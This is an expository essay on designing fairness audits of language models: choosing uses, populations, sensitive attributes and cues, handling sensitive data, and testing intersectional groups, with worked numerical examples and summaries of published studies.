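Logs contain only what people already do. To anticipate later uses, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had a language model suggest decisions about people that might someday be delegated to language models. Of the 96 topics it produced, the researchers kept 70. They rejected the unsuitable ones, including those about children, because ages such as 90 would not fit them. The remaining topics ranged from granting parole and approving an organ transplant to minting an NFT and going on a date. Each had a template that described a person in a paragraph and then asked a yes-or-no question, worded so that "yes" favored that person. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races gave 135 versions of each template, or 9,450 questions in total.

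They put the questions to Claude 2.0, converted its probability $p$ of answering "yes" into log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and measured each group's difference from a white 60-year-old man. On that scale, a difference of 1 would raise a 50% chance to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it disfavoured people over 60. This pattern was mostly consistent across the decisions. The effects of race and gender were smaller when a name indicated these attributes. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or to ignore the demographic details, reduced the average difference to about 0.15, and its decisions remained closely correlated with the original ones.

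Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that a model-written list of uses may be skewed towards those the model happens to generate. Every scenario was also a tidy paragraph, whereas a real employer would submit whole résumés. The headline scores average over the decisions, so a decision about minting an NFT counts as much as one about granting parole. The prompts combined age, gender and race, but the analysis estimated the effect of each attribute separately, so it could not show whether older Black women fared differently from what the separate estimates would predict.

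Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI drew their tasks from usage logs. They took 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent in late 2023 and early January 2024, and used a language model to help sort them into nine domains and 66 common tasks, such as creating a résumé or writing a story. The tasks covered about a third of the prompts. The researchers studied "first-person fairness", their term for fairness towards the person typing, as opposed to the applicants or borrowers an institution assesses. They reasoned that people may use a chatbot more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

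For each test they replayed a user's first message under different names, which ChatGPT could store, and a model judge compared the answers. A woman might get ideas for education projects and a man ideas for engineering projects purely by chance, because the model's answers vary anyway. The researchers therefore subtracted the pairs that went the other way:

$$H = P(\text{pair fits the stereotype}) - P(\text{pair reverses it})$$

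If each name drew education answers half the time and engineering answers the other half, 25% of pairs would fit the stereotype, 25% would reverse it, and $H$ would be zero.

On random prompts, the rate for gender was below 0.1% in every model tested. On story-writing, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2%, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. An average over all traffic would have hidden the story-writing result, which is a good argument for dividing logs into tasks before sampling from them. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. The judge's ratings matched people's closely for gender but less well for race, so the low figures for race are weaker evidence.

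These results cover English prompts from paying customers, and only the first message of each conversation. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time. The study also provides little evidence about parole or organ transplant decisions, and Tamkin and colleagues' study has the same limitation for uses such as writing bedtime stories.

### What providers test now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, devotes about seven of its 200-odd pages to bias and integrity. That part covers three tests (political even-handedness, the BBQ bias benchmark and election integrity), the same three listed in a June card from Anthropic. The standard for the political test, set out in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), is that a model should treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis.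 None of the three tests resembles the decisions about individual people that Anthropic researchers examined in 2023.

BBQ has also become so easy that it can hardly distinguish one good model from another. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on it. A provider can still use such a test to catch a new model that does worse than earlier ones.

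For the general safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI instead collected difficult conversations from real use, built around cases that existing models were not yet handling well. This is an efficient way to check whether known problems have improved. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The same would be true of a fairness audit built this way, because a disparity among the hardest cases could be much larger or smaller than the one most users encounter.

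### Language, country and institution

After choosing a use, an auditor has to choose which populations to test. Over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Relative growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia. A sample of English prompts, like Eloundou and colleagues', would therefore leave out most of today's users.

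What people ask for also depends on where they live. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making, finding and analysing images and other media accounts for 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. In those two countries, users with typically feminine names also send more messages than other users, by some of the widest margins in the data, while in Pakistan and Bangladesh usage is heavily concentrated among users with typically masculine names. An auditor who drew prompts from Pakistani logs would get mostly men's requests and could miss uses that matter to women there. Small populations may be missing from the public figures, because OpenAI publishes regional breakdowns within countries only where its privacy thresholds allow.

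Le Jeune and colleagues tested directly how much language matters. They asked 23 models from ten providers to write short stories in ten languages, each about a character with one stated attribute in one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. With 79 possible attribute values, that made 2,844 stories per model in each language and about 650,000 in all. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand. Three language models then extracted whatever else each story revealed about its main character, and the researchers looked for attributes that occurred together unusually often. Their measure was lift:

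$$\text{lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(B=b \mid A=a)}{P(B=b)}$$

If 10% of all characters worked in finance but 30% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept associations that had a lift of at least 2 and passed a significance test, then had 247 people in the UK rate how harmful each one was. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Each also produced roughly 200 benign ones. All of the models placed non-binary characters in the arts, and 12 placed Jewish characters in finance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

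About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. English stories characterised Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Rural life was linked to illiteracy almost only in languages whose stories evoked developing countries, while stories in all ten languages linked clerical work with women. Some of the difference between languages may be noise, since each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute value in each language, and a real association could pass the threshold in French and just miss it in Dutch. But benign associations were held to the same threshold and were less confined to particular languages, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

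Language is an imperfect proxy for country. The Spanish and Portuguese stories most often evoked Latin America, so a test in Spanish might miss stereotypes that matter in Spain. Le Jeune and colleagues tested no sub-Saharan African or Southeast Asian languages, because they needed native speakers to translate the prompts. ChatGPT use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, where these missing languages are spoken.

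| Study | Uses | Population | Attributes | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 70 yes-or-no decisions | English prompts | Age, gender, race | Claude 2.0 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 66 everyday tasks | English prompts from ChatGPT Plus users | Gender and race, through names | Six OpenAI models |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | Story-writing | Ten languages | 19, from age to immigration status | 23 models |

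The studies that tested many uses did so in one language, and the study that covered ten languages tested a single use. Together they don't show whether a model that screens applicants evenly in English also does so in Hindi.

Institutions differ even within one city. One hospital may serve mostly retired people and another mostly young families, and they may give the same model different instructions. Public usage data can't show these differences, so the auditor needs each hospital's own records of who sends messages, in which languages and about what. Those records will still leave out patients who telephone because the message system doesn't work for them.

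### Whose idea of harm

Barcomb and colleagues argue that Western assumptions shape the metrics, demographic categories, definitions of harm and data used in fairness tests. Their position paper draws on earlier research and contains no new measurements. They observe that speech and text models often misclassify dialects that the test data leave out, and that tests often treat a majority group's results as the norm. They want datasets made for particular countries, such as KorNAT for South Korea, and they want members of affected communities to help define fairness instead of just labelling data.

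The complaint about categories is easy to support, since a hospital in India would learn nothing about caste from Tamkin and colleagues' five racial groups. The complaint about norms is weaker in their case, because an auditor can compare any two groups regardless of which one is the baseline.

All 247 raters in *StereoTales* lived in the UK, and 89.9% were white. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a single country because they expected raters with opposing cultural assumptions to produce polarised scores that would obscure the signal. They accept that British raters may overlook some harms, and treat their counts as lower bounds. Barcomb and colleagues would regard polarised scores as a finding, because they think a fairness test should also reveal conflicts between communities' values.

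One consistent panel is reasonable for ranking 23 models, but it is much less useful to a school in Mumbai that wants to know which stories would demean its pupils. Because Le Jeune and colleagues released the data, the school could have local people rate the same associations without generating new stories. It would still have to choose the raters carefully. If most people in a town believe women should not drive lorries, a panel that mirrors the town will find a story with that message harmless, so the auditor would need to hear separately from women who want the job.

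Some of the people an auditor consults may object to the system itself. Barcomb and colleagues defend a right to refuse large language models altogether, and give the example of communities that see these models as incompatible with their environmental values. No choice of test cases can meet that objection, so the auditor should pass it on to whoever decides whether to deploy the model.

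## Choosing which sensitive attributes to test first

After picking a use and a population, an auditor must choose which groups to compare. Even without combining attributes, the number of tests grows quickly. Suppose there are 20 attributes with five values each, and the auditor presents each value in four ways: a direct statement, a name, a writing style and a voice. Across 50 uses in ten languages, that makes 200,000 tests. Five values may also be far too few. *DIA-HARM* (2026), a benchmark for systems that detect disinformation, covers 50 dialects of English alone. The detectors' F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, dropped by 1.4 to 3.6% when human-written text was in dialect.

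Merging values of a sensitive attribute saves tests but can hide a gap. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) measured how often OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered spoken questions correctly. Its accuracy was 93.8% for General American speech, 91.2% for Indian English, 89.6% for Spanish-accented speech and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented speech, so the error rate was nearly twice as high for Mandarin-accented speakers as for General American ones. An auditor who merged the last three groups in equal parts would report a gap of 4.2 points instead of 5.7. Most fairness measures encourage such merging. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) tabulates 20 measures, of which 14 handle only one sensitive attribute as defined, usually with two values.

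Auditors need to decide the order in which they test sensitive attributes. In *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) observe that researchers currently decide ad hoc which fairness concerns to measure, and warn that arbitrary choices can hide serious harms and create a false sense of security. An auditor could justify an order by legal protection, the severity of the harm, the number of people exposed, earlier evidence of a disparity, or what the affected groups want. These grounds often favor different attributes.

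### What the law lists

Legal protection is the easiest reason to defend for testing an attribute first, because a disparity on a protected attribute can expose a deployer to a lawsuit and may give the people it harms a remedy. But there is no single list of protected attributes. In the United States, the main federal employment discrimination statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act. EU directives require member states to pass laws against discrimination, and Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination by EU institutions and by member states when they implement EU law.

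| Attribute | US federal employment statutes | EU employment directives | EU Charter, Article 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | Race, colour, national origin | Racial or ethnic origin | Race, colour, ethnic origin, national minority |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes, as part of "sex" since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Religion or belief | Religion or belief |
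| Age | 40 and over | Any age | Any age |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genetic information | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Language | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Political opinion | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Social origin, property, birth | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

The Charter introduces its list with the words "such as", so it can cover other attributes. The American lists are closed, although regulators can interpret an entry broadly. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, treats a decision based on a foreign accent as possible discrimination by national origin.

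The legal lists of protected attributes also vary with how a system is used. The US Fair Housing Act adds familial status, which mainly means having children at home, and omits age. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act adds marital status and income from public assistance. EU directives forbid discrimination by race and sex in the supply of goods and services, but the directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work and training for work. Many member states have broader laws. A European hospital that tested only the attributes the directives cover for services would leave out age and disability, even though both matter in health care.

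A legal list of protected attributes is therefore a minimum for one use in one place. The list also doesn't rank its attributes, so a deployer that can test only three still has to decide which three.

### Harm, exposure and evidence

Suppose attribute A affects 50% of a model's users and does each of them a harm of 1, while attribute B affects 2% and does each of them a harm of 10. A might be a slightly curter tone towards women, and B a dialect that leads a hospital's drafts to miss urgent symptoms. The expected harm per user is

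$$0.5 \times 1 = 0.5 \text{ for A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.02 \times 10 = 0.2 \text{ for B}$$

An auditor who wants to reduce total harm would test A first. One who gives priority to the worst-off would test B first, because the people B affects fare worse than anyone A affects. This example illustrates a choice between values, not a standard audit method, and better data on either attribute would not settle that choice.

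An auditor with a view in between could raise each harm to a power $k$ before multiplying it by the share of users affected. With $k=1$ the result is expected harm. B ranks above A once $10^k$ exceeds 25, at a $k$ of about 1.4, and as $k$ grows the ranking approaches strict priority for the worst-off. Publishing $k$ at least lets others see how much the ranking depends on it.

Harm scores are hard to assign because the same error can have different consequences in different settings. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) describes companies that transcribe and score interview answers, schools that use voice AI for reading tests, and tools that listen during doctors' visits. The same misheard word could lose somebody a job, lower a mark or put an error in a medical record. It can also be unclear whether a difference in treatment helps or harms a group. *Study finds more AI praise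 for Black students, softer treatment of females* (del Guidice, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that submitted 600 essays by eighth-grade pupils to four models, which gave more praise to essays by Black students. If that praise replaces criticism that other pupils get, Black students learn less from the feedback.

Exposure is sometimes easier to count, but the size of a group doesn't always measure it. Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, put the number of people who speak that dialect at over 30 million. An auditor needs to know how many of them use it with the model being audited, and people switch dialects depending on whom they are addressing.

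Both rankings above also assume that the disparities exist, which an auditor can only guess before testing. If A had a 2% chance of producing the harm described and B a 40% chance, the expected harms would fall to 0.01 and 0.08, and B would come first even for an auditor who cared only about the total.

Research on people is one source for such guesses, since models learn from what people write. A review of 27 hiring studies, with 4,576 participants in six countries, found that participants consistently favoured candidates with standard accents, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. This is a good reason to put accent near the top of the list for a model that scores interviews. Accent should not move down the list merely because the model is new. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, and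 they dispute the common assumption that the gaps between accents steadily shrink as systems get larger and newer.

Evidence of no disparity needs more care because it can depend on how replies are scored and on which quality is measured. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) collected 2,880 scores for the helpfulness of models' replies to speech in six accents. When a model judge scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, many replies got a 3, and accent had no significant overall effect ($p = 0.33$). When the judge compared replies to two accents directly, replies to Eastern European speakers did worst, winning 31.6% of comparisons and losing to every other accent. On respectfulness, 88% of comparisons were ties. An auditor who had looked only at the separate scores, or only at respectfulness, might have given accent a lower priority without good reason.

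Finally, affected people can suggest attributes that nobody else would have considered. Chowdhury Abdullah, a computer scientist at Dalhousie University in Canada, grew up in Chittagong speaking one of the most looked-down-upon dialects in Bangladesh. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), people who heard him speak guessed where he was from, then made assumptions about his education and abilities. He later studied whether language models do the same. As with the choice of uses, though, an auditor will hear most easily from groups that have researchers and organised advocates.

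### How the model learns of the attribute

An auditor who chooses to test race must also decide how to indicate it to the model. Different cues for the same attribute can give different, even opposite, results.

The simplest cue is a direct statement, such as "the applicant is a Black woman". It makes clear which attribute is being tested, but it can sound unnatural. People mention that a president is Black more often than they mention that one is white, so a template that inserts "white" may produce an odd sentence, and the model may be reacting to the odd wording. Stating an attribute can also make the model answer more cautiously. Names are more natural but indicate the attribute less reliably, and Tamkin and colleagues found smaller effects of race and gender with names than with direct statements.

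The dialect a person writes in can indicate their group. In the 1960s, sociolinguists played recordings of the same speaker using different languages or dialects and asked listeners to judge the speaker's character. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) adapted this matched guise technique to the models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by measuring which traits they associated with writers of African American English and Standard American English. The models' stereotypes in response to dialect were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans ever recorded in experiments, although their stereotypes were more positive when race was explicit. In hypothetical decisions, the models were more likely to give speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs, to convict them and to sentence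 them to death.

An auditor who had tested those models only on stated race would have reached the wrong conclusion about how they treated many Black users. The problem persists in newer models. Wu and colleagues found that six of them systematically favored Standard American English when continuing a passage, even when the passage was in African American English.

African American English differs from the standard dialect in both the race it suggests and its prestige, so either could explain the result of these comparisons. Abdullah and his supervisor, Rita Orji, therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which differ in prestige but not in nationality. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties, and gave them to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour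 or roommate. According to Dalhousie News, the researchers measured how strongly each model relied on words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" or "shady" and "unstable", and collected over half a million scores, at least 16 for every combination of sentence, model and setting.

The study found that models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026), Abdullah says this bias lies in the probabilities a model gives to words, so ordinary tests of its finished text will not catch it. That seems too strong, because a model that is more likely to call Pidgin speakers irresponsible should use the word more often in a large enough sample of its answers. The bias is harder to detect in a model that helps a landlord choose tenants, which may never be asked to describe anyone and could show the prejudice only in whom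 it recommends. An auditor without access to the probabilities would have to test those recommendations.

Stating a person's identity can produce more bias than implying it. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that all the models it tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the same bias in decisions. Telling a model that someone spoke a German dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in that dialect. Perhaps developers have trained models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, but not when it mentions that a person speaks Bavarian. Whatever the cause, an auditor can't assume that the same kind of cue will always reveal the most bias.

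When a model takes speech as input, accent becomes another attribute to test. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, November 2026) describes a University of Washington study of interviews and tests in which all the speakers read the same script. Google's and OpenAI's models gave the Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than the American and British ones. Because the script was the same, the gap can't come from differences in what people said, but it could come from how fluently they read. The purpose of the score also matters. A test of spoken English may legitimately measure pronunciation, while an interview for an accounting job should measure it only as far as colleagues and clients need to understand the person.

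Auditors must also choose accents that models are likely to treat differently. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) turned the BBQ questions into speech and compared American with British speakers. On questions whose text contained the answer, each of the two models' scores differed by at most 2.5 percentage points between accents in all six single-attribute categories reported. One model's accuracy differed by about 25 points on questions that combined race and socio-economic status. American and British speakers also did best in the University of Washington study, so the small differences between them are weak evidence of how models treat Nigerian speakers.

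Which attributes to test first also depends on how the model will be used. *VIBE* (2026) tested audio models on five open-ended tasks and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted with the speaker's accent. On recordings of 24 speakers, the average shift was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. A provider of a general chatbot might therefore rank accent higher than an employer would, even though hiring is the use that lawmakers worry about. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) put spoken multiple-choice questions to nine models and found that changing the speaker's gender mattered much less than changing the language or the order of the options. An auditor who changes the language or option order along with the speaker could easily mistake the effect for one of gender.

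Other cues receive less attention. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired identical recordings with different faces to test whether a speaker's apparent race changed a model's rating of their language skills. They found that the effect differed between English and Korean. Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026) describes a Johns Hopkins study in which chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. Mirroring a user's tone might produce the same result, so an auditor would want to vary formality separately from gender.

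A sensible default is to use the cues that the deployed system will receive. For the employer's résumé screener, these are names, schools and club memberships. For the hospital, they are spelling, dialect and the details in patients' messages, and for a video interview, they are voices and faces. Comparing texts with identical meanings isolates the effect of dialect, but it is less realistic because people who speak different dialects often talk about different things. The 2024 dialect study made both kinds of comparison, using translations with identical meanings and texts with different meanings.

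### Attributes missing from the usual lists

Caste appears in none of the US or EU lists above, although Article 15 of India's constitution names it alongside religion, race, sex and place of birth. University of Washington researchers (2024) tested eight popular models in conversations about race and caste, partly because recruiters were starting to use chatbots with applicants. Seven of the eight produced significant amounts of biased text, particularly about caste. An auditor who copied the list from American employment law would have tested race but not caste.

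Class and schooling are harder to place. The EU Charter covers social origin and property, but employers openly select people by their education, and models that screen start-ups for investors have favoured founders from elite universities. Whether that preference is unfair depends on what schooling is supposed to show. Truong and colleagues separate "morally arbitrary" factors, which should not affect what a person gets, from "morally decisive" ones, which can justify a difference. If $b$ is the benefit a person receives, $d$ the decisive factors and $s$ and $s'$ any two sets of arbitrary ones, fairness requires

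$$F(b \mid s, d) = F(b \mid s', d)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the benefit. Equalized odds is a special case in which $d$ is whether an applicant can do the job and $b$ is a recommendation. The formula makes an auditor write down which factors are which, and much of the disagreement over a particular audit is about that division.

Arbitrary factors can be hard to separate from decisive ones. The paper lists writing style and slang among the factors that could be arbitrary, and literacy among those that could be decisive, but a model that reads a patient's message sees literacy mainly through writing style. The school's tutor may reasonably give a simpler explanation to a pupil who reads poorly, but a hospital should not give a less careful answer to a message about chest pain because it is misspelled. Literacy could therefore be a decisive factor in one use and a sensitive attribute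 in another, and the auditor has to decide which it is for each use.

Other candidates include a strong regional identity, physical appearance, a criminal record, homelessness and being a carer. The list could go on indefinitely, so an auditor needs a reason for each addition. Two useful reasons are that the system receives some cue to the attribute, and that people already treat those with the attribute badly in the same setting.

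### Recording people's attributes

Auditors can run matched-pair tests without information about real people, because they make up the applicants, but they need such information to check how often a system fails its actual users. A hospital that wants to know whether its drafts miss more emergencies among one ethnic group has to know which patients belong to that group. Without those labels, a disparity can go unnoticed for years. Raman and colleagues argue that gathering this information can itself reduce unfairness, since public audits of predictive policing systems, for example, have led authorities to suspend or change them.

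The case against collecting sensitive labels is that they can harm the people they describe. Someone may steal them, or a later government or owner may use them for another purpose. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands used population registers that recorded religion to find Jews. A record of sexual orientation is dangerous in countries that punish gay people, and a record of immigration status can be dangerous almost anywhere. Publishing only averages does not always protect people, because if a school has only two deaf pupils, their average reveals a good deal about both. Raman and colleagues accept that transparency can cause harm when it exposes sensitive information.

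Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process data on ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion, trade union membership and health only under strict exceptions (Papageorgiou, 2024, *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*). Sex and age are not on that list, so they are legally easier to record, which is one more reason audits tend to start with them. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, creates an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, but only to the extent strictly necessary.

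Organisations sometimes guess people's sensitive attributes to avoid asking for them. Banks and regulators in the United States have estimated ethnicity from surnames and addresses. In Europe, the GDPR still applies to such guesses. Papageorgiou argues that a guessed ethnicity counts as sensitive data even when it is wrong, and that a postcode used to make the guess can count too.

Guessing also distorts the result. Suppose a group accounts for 20% of a hospital's emergencies, and the system misses 10% of them, compared with 5% of everybody else's. A classifier correctly labels 80% of the group and wrongly adds 10% of the others. If those mistakes are unrelated to which emergencies the system misses, the auditor would measure

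$$\frac{0.16 \times 10\% + 0.08 \times 5\%}{0.24} = 8.3\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.04 \times 10\% + 0.72 \times 5\%}{0.76} = 5.3\%$$

The measured gap is three points, but the true gap is five. An auditor who knew the classifier's error rates could correct for this, but Papageorgiou notes that the reported accuracy of such tools is often unreliable and varies between groups. The classifier's mistakes may also be related to the outcome. For example, patients whose surnames are atypical for their ethnic group might also write in a different dialect, which could make the measured gap too large or too small.

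A hospital could instead ask a sample of patients to volunteer their details for the audit, store the answers separately from medical records, and delete the answers once it has calculated the rates. But people who distrust the hospital are less likely to answer, and they may be the ones it treats worst. If an attribute is too dangerous to record at all, an auditor can use invented cases, such as two messages about the same symptoms, one from a man who mentions his wife and one from a man who mentions his husband. This can show whether the model reacts to the cue without revealing anyone's sexual orientation, but it can't show how often gay patients get bad advice in practice.

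### Attributes that nobody tests

If the estimates of harm, exposure and likelihood are roughly right, auditors who test attributes in ranked order should find more serious disparities for the same money than those who test in an arbitrary order. Ranking also lets outsiders challenge the auditor's reasons. Its main fault is that the estimates improve only for the attributes that are tested.

Suppose an auditor estimates a 5% chance that dialect causes a serious disparity, and tests only attributes with a chance of 10% or more. A year later the estimate for dialect is still 5%, whether or not the disparity exists, because the auditor never tested it. Meanwhile, each disparity found in race or gender justifies more tests of those attributes. Dialect's low ranking may even come to look well supported because nobody has reported a problem with it.

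Something like this seems to have happened with race. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, who worked on the 2024 dialect study, said in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* that companies were "playing whack-a-mole" and had improved only where critics had already complained. The study found that training models on human preferences widened the difference between their overt and covert stereotypes, which would have looked like progress in tests that stated a person's race.

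One remedy is to reserve some tests for attributes low on the list or missing from it. Suppose an auditor can test five attributes each quarter. Four tests could go to the top of the list, and the fifth could rotate through 15 neglected attributes, covering them all within four years. Drawing the fifth attribute at random each quarter would be worse, because any given attribute would have a 33% chance of remaining untested after four years. The reserve takes up a fifth of the tests, and most of those reserved tests will probably find nothing. An auditor who considers four years too long could run smaller tests on more attributes, but these might miss all but the largest gaps.

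A rotation covers only the attributes that someone has thought to name. To find others, an auditor can start from bad answers and look for what their prompts have in common. The hospital could collect the drafts that its doctors had to correct most heavily and look for shared features in the patients' messages, such as phrases translated from another language or indirect descriptions of symptoms. Le Jeune and colleagues did something similar when they let models fill in details about characters that the prompts had left open. A search through enough features will turn up some coincidences, so the hospital should check any pattern on new messages before treating it as a disparity. It should also publish a list of the attributes it has not tested, such as caste or schooling, so that readers don't assume it tested them and found no disparity.

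## Testing combinations of attributes

A fairness audit that tests sex and race separately can miss discrimination against Black women. A US court made this mistake in 1976, when it rejected a claim by five Black women that General Motors' seniority-based layoffs had discriminated against them. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, but those women were white. The court also suggested that the plaintiffs join a separate lawsuit about race. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw discussed the case in the 1989 article that introduced the term "intersectionality".

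Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a model recommends 400 of them.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 76 of 160 (47.5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White applicants | 212 of 560 (37.9%) | 108 of 240 (45%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| Both races | 288 of 720 (40%) | 112 of 280 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

The model recommends 40% of men, 40% of women, and the same share of Black and white applicants, but only 10% of Black women. At 40%, it would have recommended 16 Black women instead of four. This shortfall doesn't show up in the comparison by race because the model recommends 12 more Black men than it would at 40%, or in the comparison by sex because it recommends 12 more white women.

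Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a model approves only Black men and white women, which can look fair when race and gender are checked separately. Such results can arise without anyone intending them, and they found similar violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making models fair often balanced each attribute separately but left substantial disparities between intersectional groups.

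### What the guarantees cover

No model that makes mistakes can be fair to every possible group, because one possible group consists of exactly the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness only across a stated class of groups that simple rules on the sensitive attributes can pick out. One such class contains every group that joins attribute values with "and", such as disabled Hindu men. For every group $g$ in the class, they require

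$$P(g)\,\bigl|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid g) - P(\hat{Y}=1)\bigr| \le \gamma$$

where $P(g)$ is the group's share of the population and $\gamma$ is the tolerance. In the table, Black women make up 4% of applicants and fall 30 points below the overall rate, which gives $0.04 \times 0.30 = 0.012$. A similar condition covers false positive rates.

The five attributes in the earlier example have 3, 5, 4, 2 and 6 values. Joining values of different attributes with "and" gives 2,519 groups, counting those defined by a single value: 20 with one attribute, 155 with two, 580 with three, 1,044 with four and 720 with all five. A computer can check that many in moments if it has the data. With 30 yes-or-no attributes there would be about 200 trillion groups, too many to check one by one.

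Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing for unfair groups is as hard as a problem called weak agnostic learning, which is to find a rule that beats chance whenever some rule in the class beats it by a larger margin. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants but 90% of a group that makes up a quarter of them. Guessing "approved" for the group's members and "rejected" for everyone else will be right 70% of the time. An unfair group therefore gives a rule for predicting the model's decisions from sensitive attributes alone, so a program that can find such rules can also find unfair groups. The converse also holds. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve either problem quickly on every dataset, even when the groups are defined only by attributes joined with "and".

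Searching for unfair groups is hard in the worst case, but programs routinely learn useful rules from real data, and Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to do the search. On a dataset about crime in American communities, they trained a model with approximately equal false positive rates across every group that a weighted sum of 18 attributes could define. Regression can miss an unfair group, however, so a search that finds none doesn't prove that none exists.

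Multicalibration, from Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, applies the same idea to scores. Ordinary calibration lets a lender give every member of a poor community a score of 0.3 if 30% of them repay. The scores are right on average, but members who would almost certainly repay can't get a loan. Multicalibration requires the score $R$ to be accurate within every sufficiently large group in the class:

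$$\bigl|P(Y=1 \mid R=v, g) - v\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

If a simple rule, such as one based on years in steady work, can pick out the community's reliable borrowers, the lender must give them accurate scores too. Such groups need not be defined by a sensitive attribute.

The training method finds a group whose scores are wrong, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more. The number of training examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but its running time grows in proportion to that number. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that learning such a model is also, in general, as hard as weak agnostic learning. The corrections barely reduce accuracy, but they don't equalise error rates. The researchers defend this with the example of Tay-Sachs disease. It is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews, so a genetic test that lowered their scores to match everyone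 else's would mislead them.

Multicalibration can't repair biased records, and it can't protect reliable borrowers if the data doesn't distinguish them from other borrowers. Like ordinary calibration, it requires a score from the model, so a hospital couldn't use it to check a model that only drafts replies.

### Choosing the combinations

An auditor can test a language model on any combination of attributes, however rare, by inventing applicants who have it. The cost of collecting the model's answers limits how many combinations the auditor can test.

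| What the auditor tests | Number for one use in one language | Number for 50 uses in 10 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute groups | 20 | 10,000 |
| Two-attribute groups | 155 | 77,500 |
| Fewest profiles that show every pair of values | 30 | 15,000 |
| All full profiles | 720 | 360,000 |
| Ten groups named in advance | 10 | 5,000 |

Testing all 720 profiles makes good use of the answers, because each one counts towards several groups. With ten answers per profile, or 7,200 in all, every combination of race and religion has 240 answers and every combination of sex and disability has 1,200. The auditor can then compare combinations of two attributes fairly precisely, but can learn little about any single profile from its ten answers.

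Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, a set of test cases in which every pair of values from different attributes appears at least once. Race has five values and religion six, which makes 30 pairs. Each profile can show only one of these pairs, so the auditor needs at least 30 profiles. Thirty are enough if the auditor spreads the values of sex, age and disability carefully across them.

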